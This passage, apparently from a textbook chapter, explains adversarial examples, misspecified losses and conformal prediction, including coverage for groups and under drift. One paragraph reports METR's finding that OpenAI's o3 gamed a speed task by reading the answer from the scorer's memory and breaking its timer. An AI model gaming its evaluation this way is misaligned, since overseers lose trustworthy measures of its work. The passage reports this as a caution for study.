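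An attacker goes further and searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained an image network that was right on 95.2% of ordinary CIFAR10 test images. When they let an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see, accuracy fell to 3.5%. Training on attacked images raised this to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 87.3%. These attacks don't violate the i.i.d. bound, because such images almost never occur by chance, but an attacker can supply one every time. Novikoff's limit on the perceptron's mistakes also holds for inputs an attacker chooses, as long as they preserve the margin.

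### When the loss leaves something out

Even with the right distribution, a bound limits only the loss that someone specified. For the rule learner, a guarantee of the best possible accuracy would have favoured the more dangerous model. When Ambrosino and colleagues penalised both kinds of error equally, the chosen rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but they did so by labelling 98.9% of patients low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The setting that satisfied the clinicians gave a death in the low-risk group 30 times the penalty of a needless "high risk" label, and its overall accuracy was only 44.6%.

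More capable systems can find gaps in a score that nobody anticipated. In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR described a task in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program and was scored on its running time. The model instead wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it and prevented the timer from working properly. METR found attempts to exploit the scoring in about 30% of o3's runs on a set of AI research tasks. A proof that such a system would score highly on new tasks would not guarantee that it would write faster programs.

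### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee for any learner, however opaque. Instead of bounding the error of a single prediction, it surrounds the prediction with a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Train a model on part of the data.
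2. Use it to predict the remaining n examples, the *calibration set*, and record the size of each error.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to get a whole number k. Let q be the k-th smallest error.
4. For a new example, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose a model of house prices makes these errors on nine calibration houses, in thousands of pounds: 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 18, 22, 30 and 55. For 80% coverage, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 30. If the model predicts £250,000 for a new house, the range is £220,000 to £280,000.

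The proof only requires the ten houses to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution always are. The new house's error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest and so on. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and in that case it is no larger than q. (Ties can only raise the chance.)

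This argument does not depend on the model, so a network trained on shuffled labels gets the same coverage as a good one, but its ranges will be much wider. A small calibration set can also make the ranges wide when high coverage is required. In the example, q rises to 55 for 90% coverage. For 95%, k would be 10, but there are only nine calibration errors, so the only valid range includes every possible price.

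The 80% is an average over calibration sets as well as new houses. With nine calibration houses, the coverage of a particular q can easily be 70% or 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, coverage is usually within a percentage point or two of the target.

### Coverage for groups and individuals

A method can have high average coverage and still fail completely for a small group. If 5% of patients have asthma, a method that covers none of them can reach 90% coverage overall by covering 94.7% of the others.

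Calibrating each group separately fixes this for groups named in advance. Each group needs at least 19 examples for a finite range at 95% coverage. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès have extended the idea to overlapping groups.

No method can give the same guarantee for every individual. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, showed that if the features are continuous and nothing is known about the distribution, guaranteeing coverage at each exact combination of features generally requires infinitely wide ranges. The calibration set almost never contains another patient with exactly the same measurements, which is the same difficulty as in the no-free-lunch theorem. The "90%" a patient hears is therefore not necessarily the chance that the range is right for someone just like them.

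Separate calibration would not have solved the pneumonia problem. The asthmatic patients' calibration records would also have come from hospital, so the ranges' coverage would have been guaranteed only for asthmatics treated there.

### Coverage under drift

Exchangeability fails when the distribution changes over time. If only the inputs change, and the user knows how much more or less common each kind has become, weighting the calibration errors to match restores the guarantee, as Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019. In practice, users have to estimate the weights, and the method still assumes that the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same.

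Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues later showed that users can give more weight to recent examples without knowing what has changed. Coverage then falls short of the target by at most a weighted measure of how far the data are from exchangeable. This bound explains why the method tolerates slow drift, but the measure is unknown, so users can't calculate their actual coverage from it.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) took a different approach that requires no assumption about the data. Their method adjusts the working miss rate αₜ after each prediction:

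αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ·(α − missₜ)

Here α is the target, γ is a small step size, and missₜ is 1 if the range missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next range. If αₜ falls below 0, the range includes everything and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the range is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the adjustments shows that after T predictions the average miss rate differs from α by at most

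(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With α and α₁ at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the difference is at most 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 predictions, even if an opponent chooses the data. After 1,000 predictions, the limit is 18 points, which is of little use. In 2024, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Barber and Stephen Bates showed that a step size that shrinks over time keeps a long-run guarantee of this kind and lets the ranges stabilize if the data are i.i.d.

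A long-run average is a weak guarantee, however, because a forecaster who reports "any price at all" nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage. The method also needs the true outcome after each prediction. In the pneumonia case, it would start to adjust only after patients sent home because of its predictions had died.
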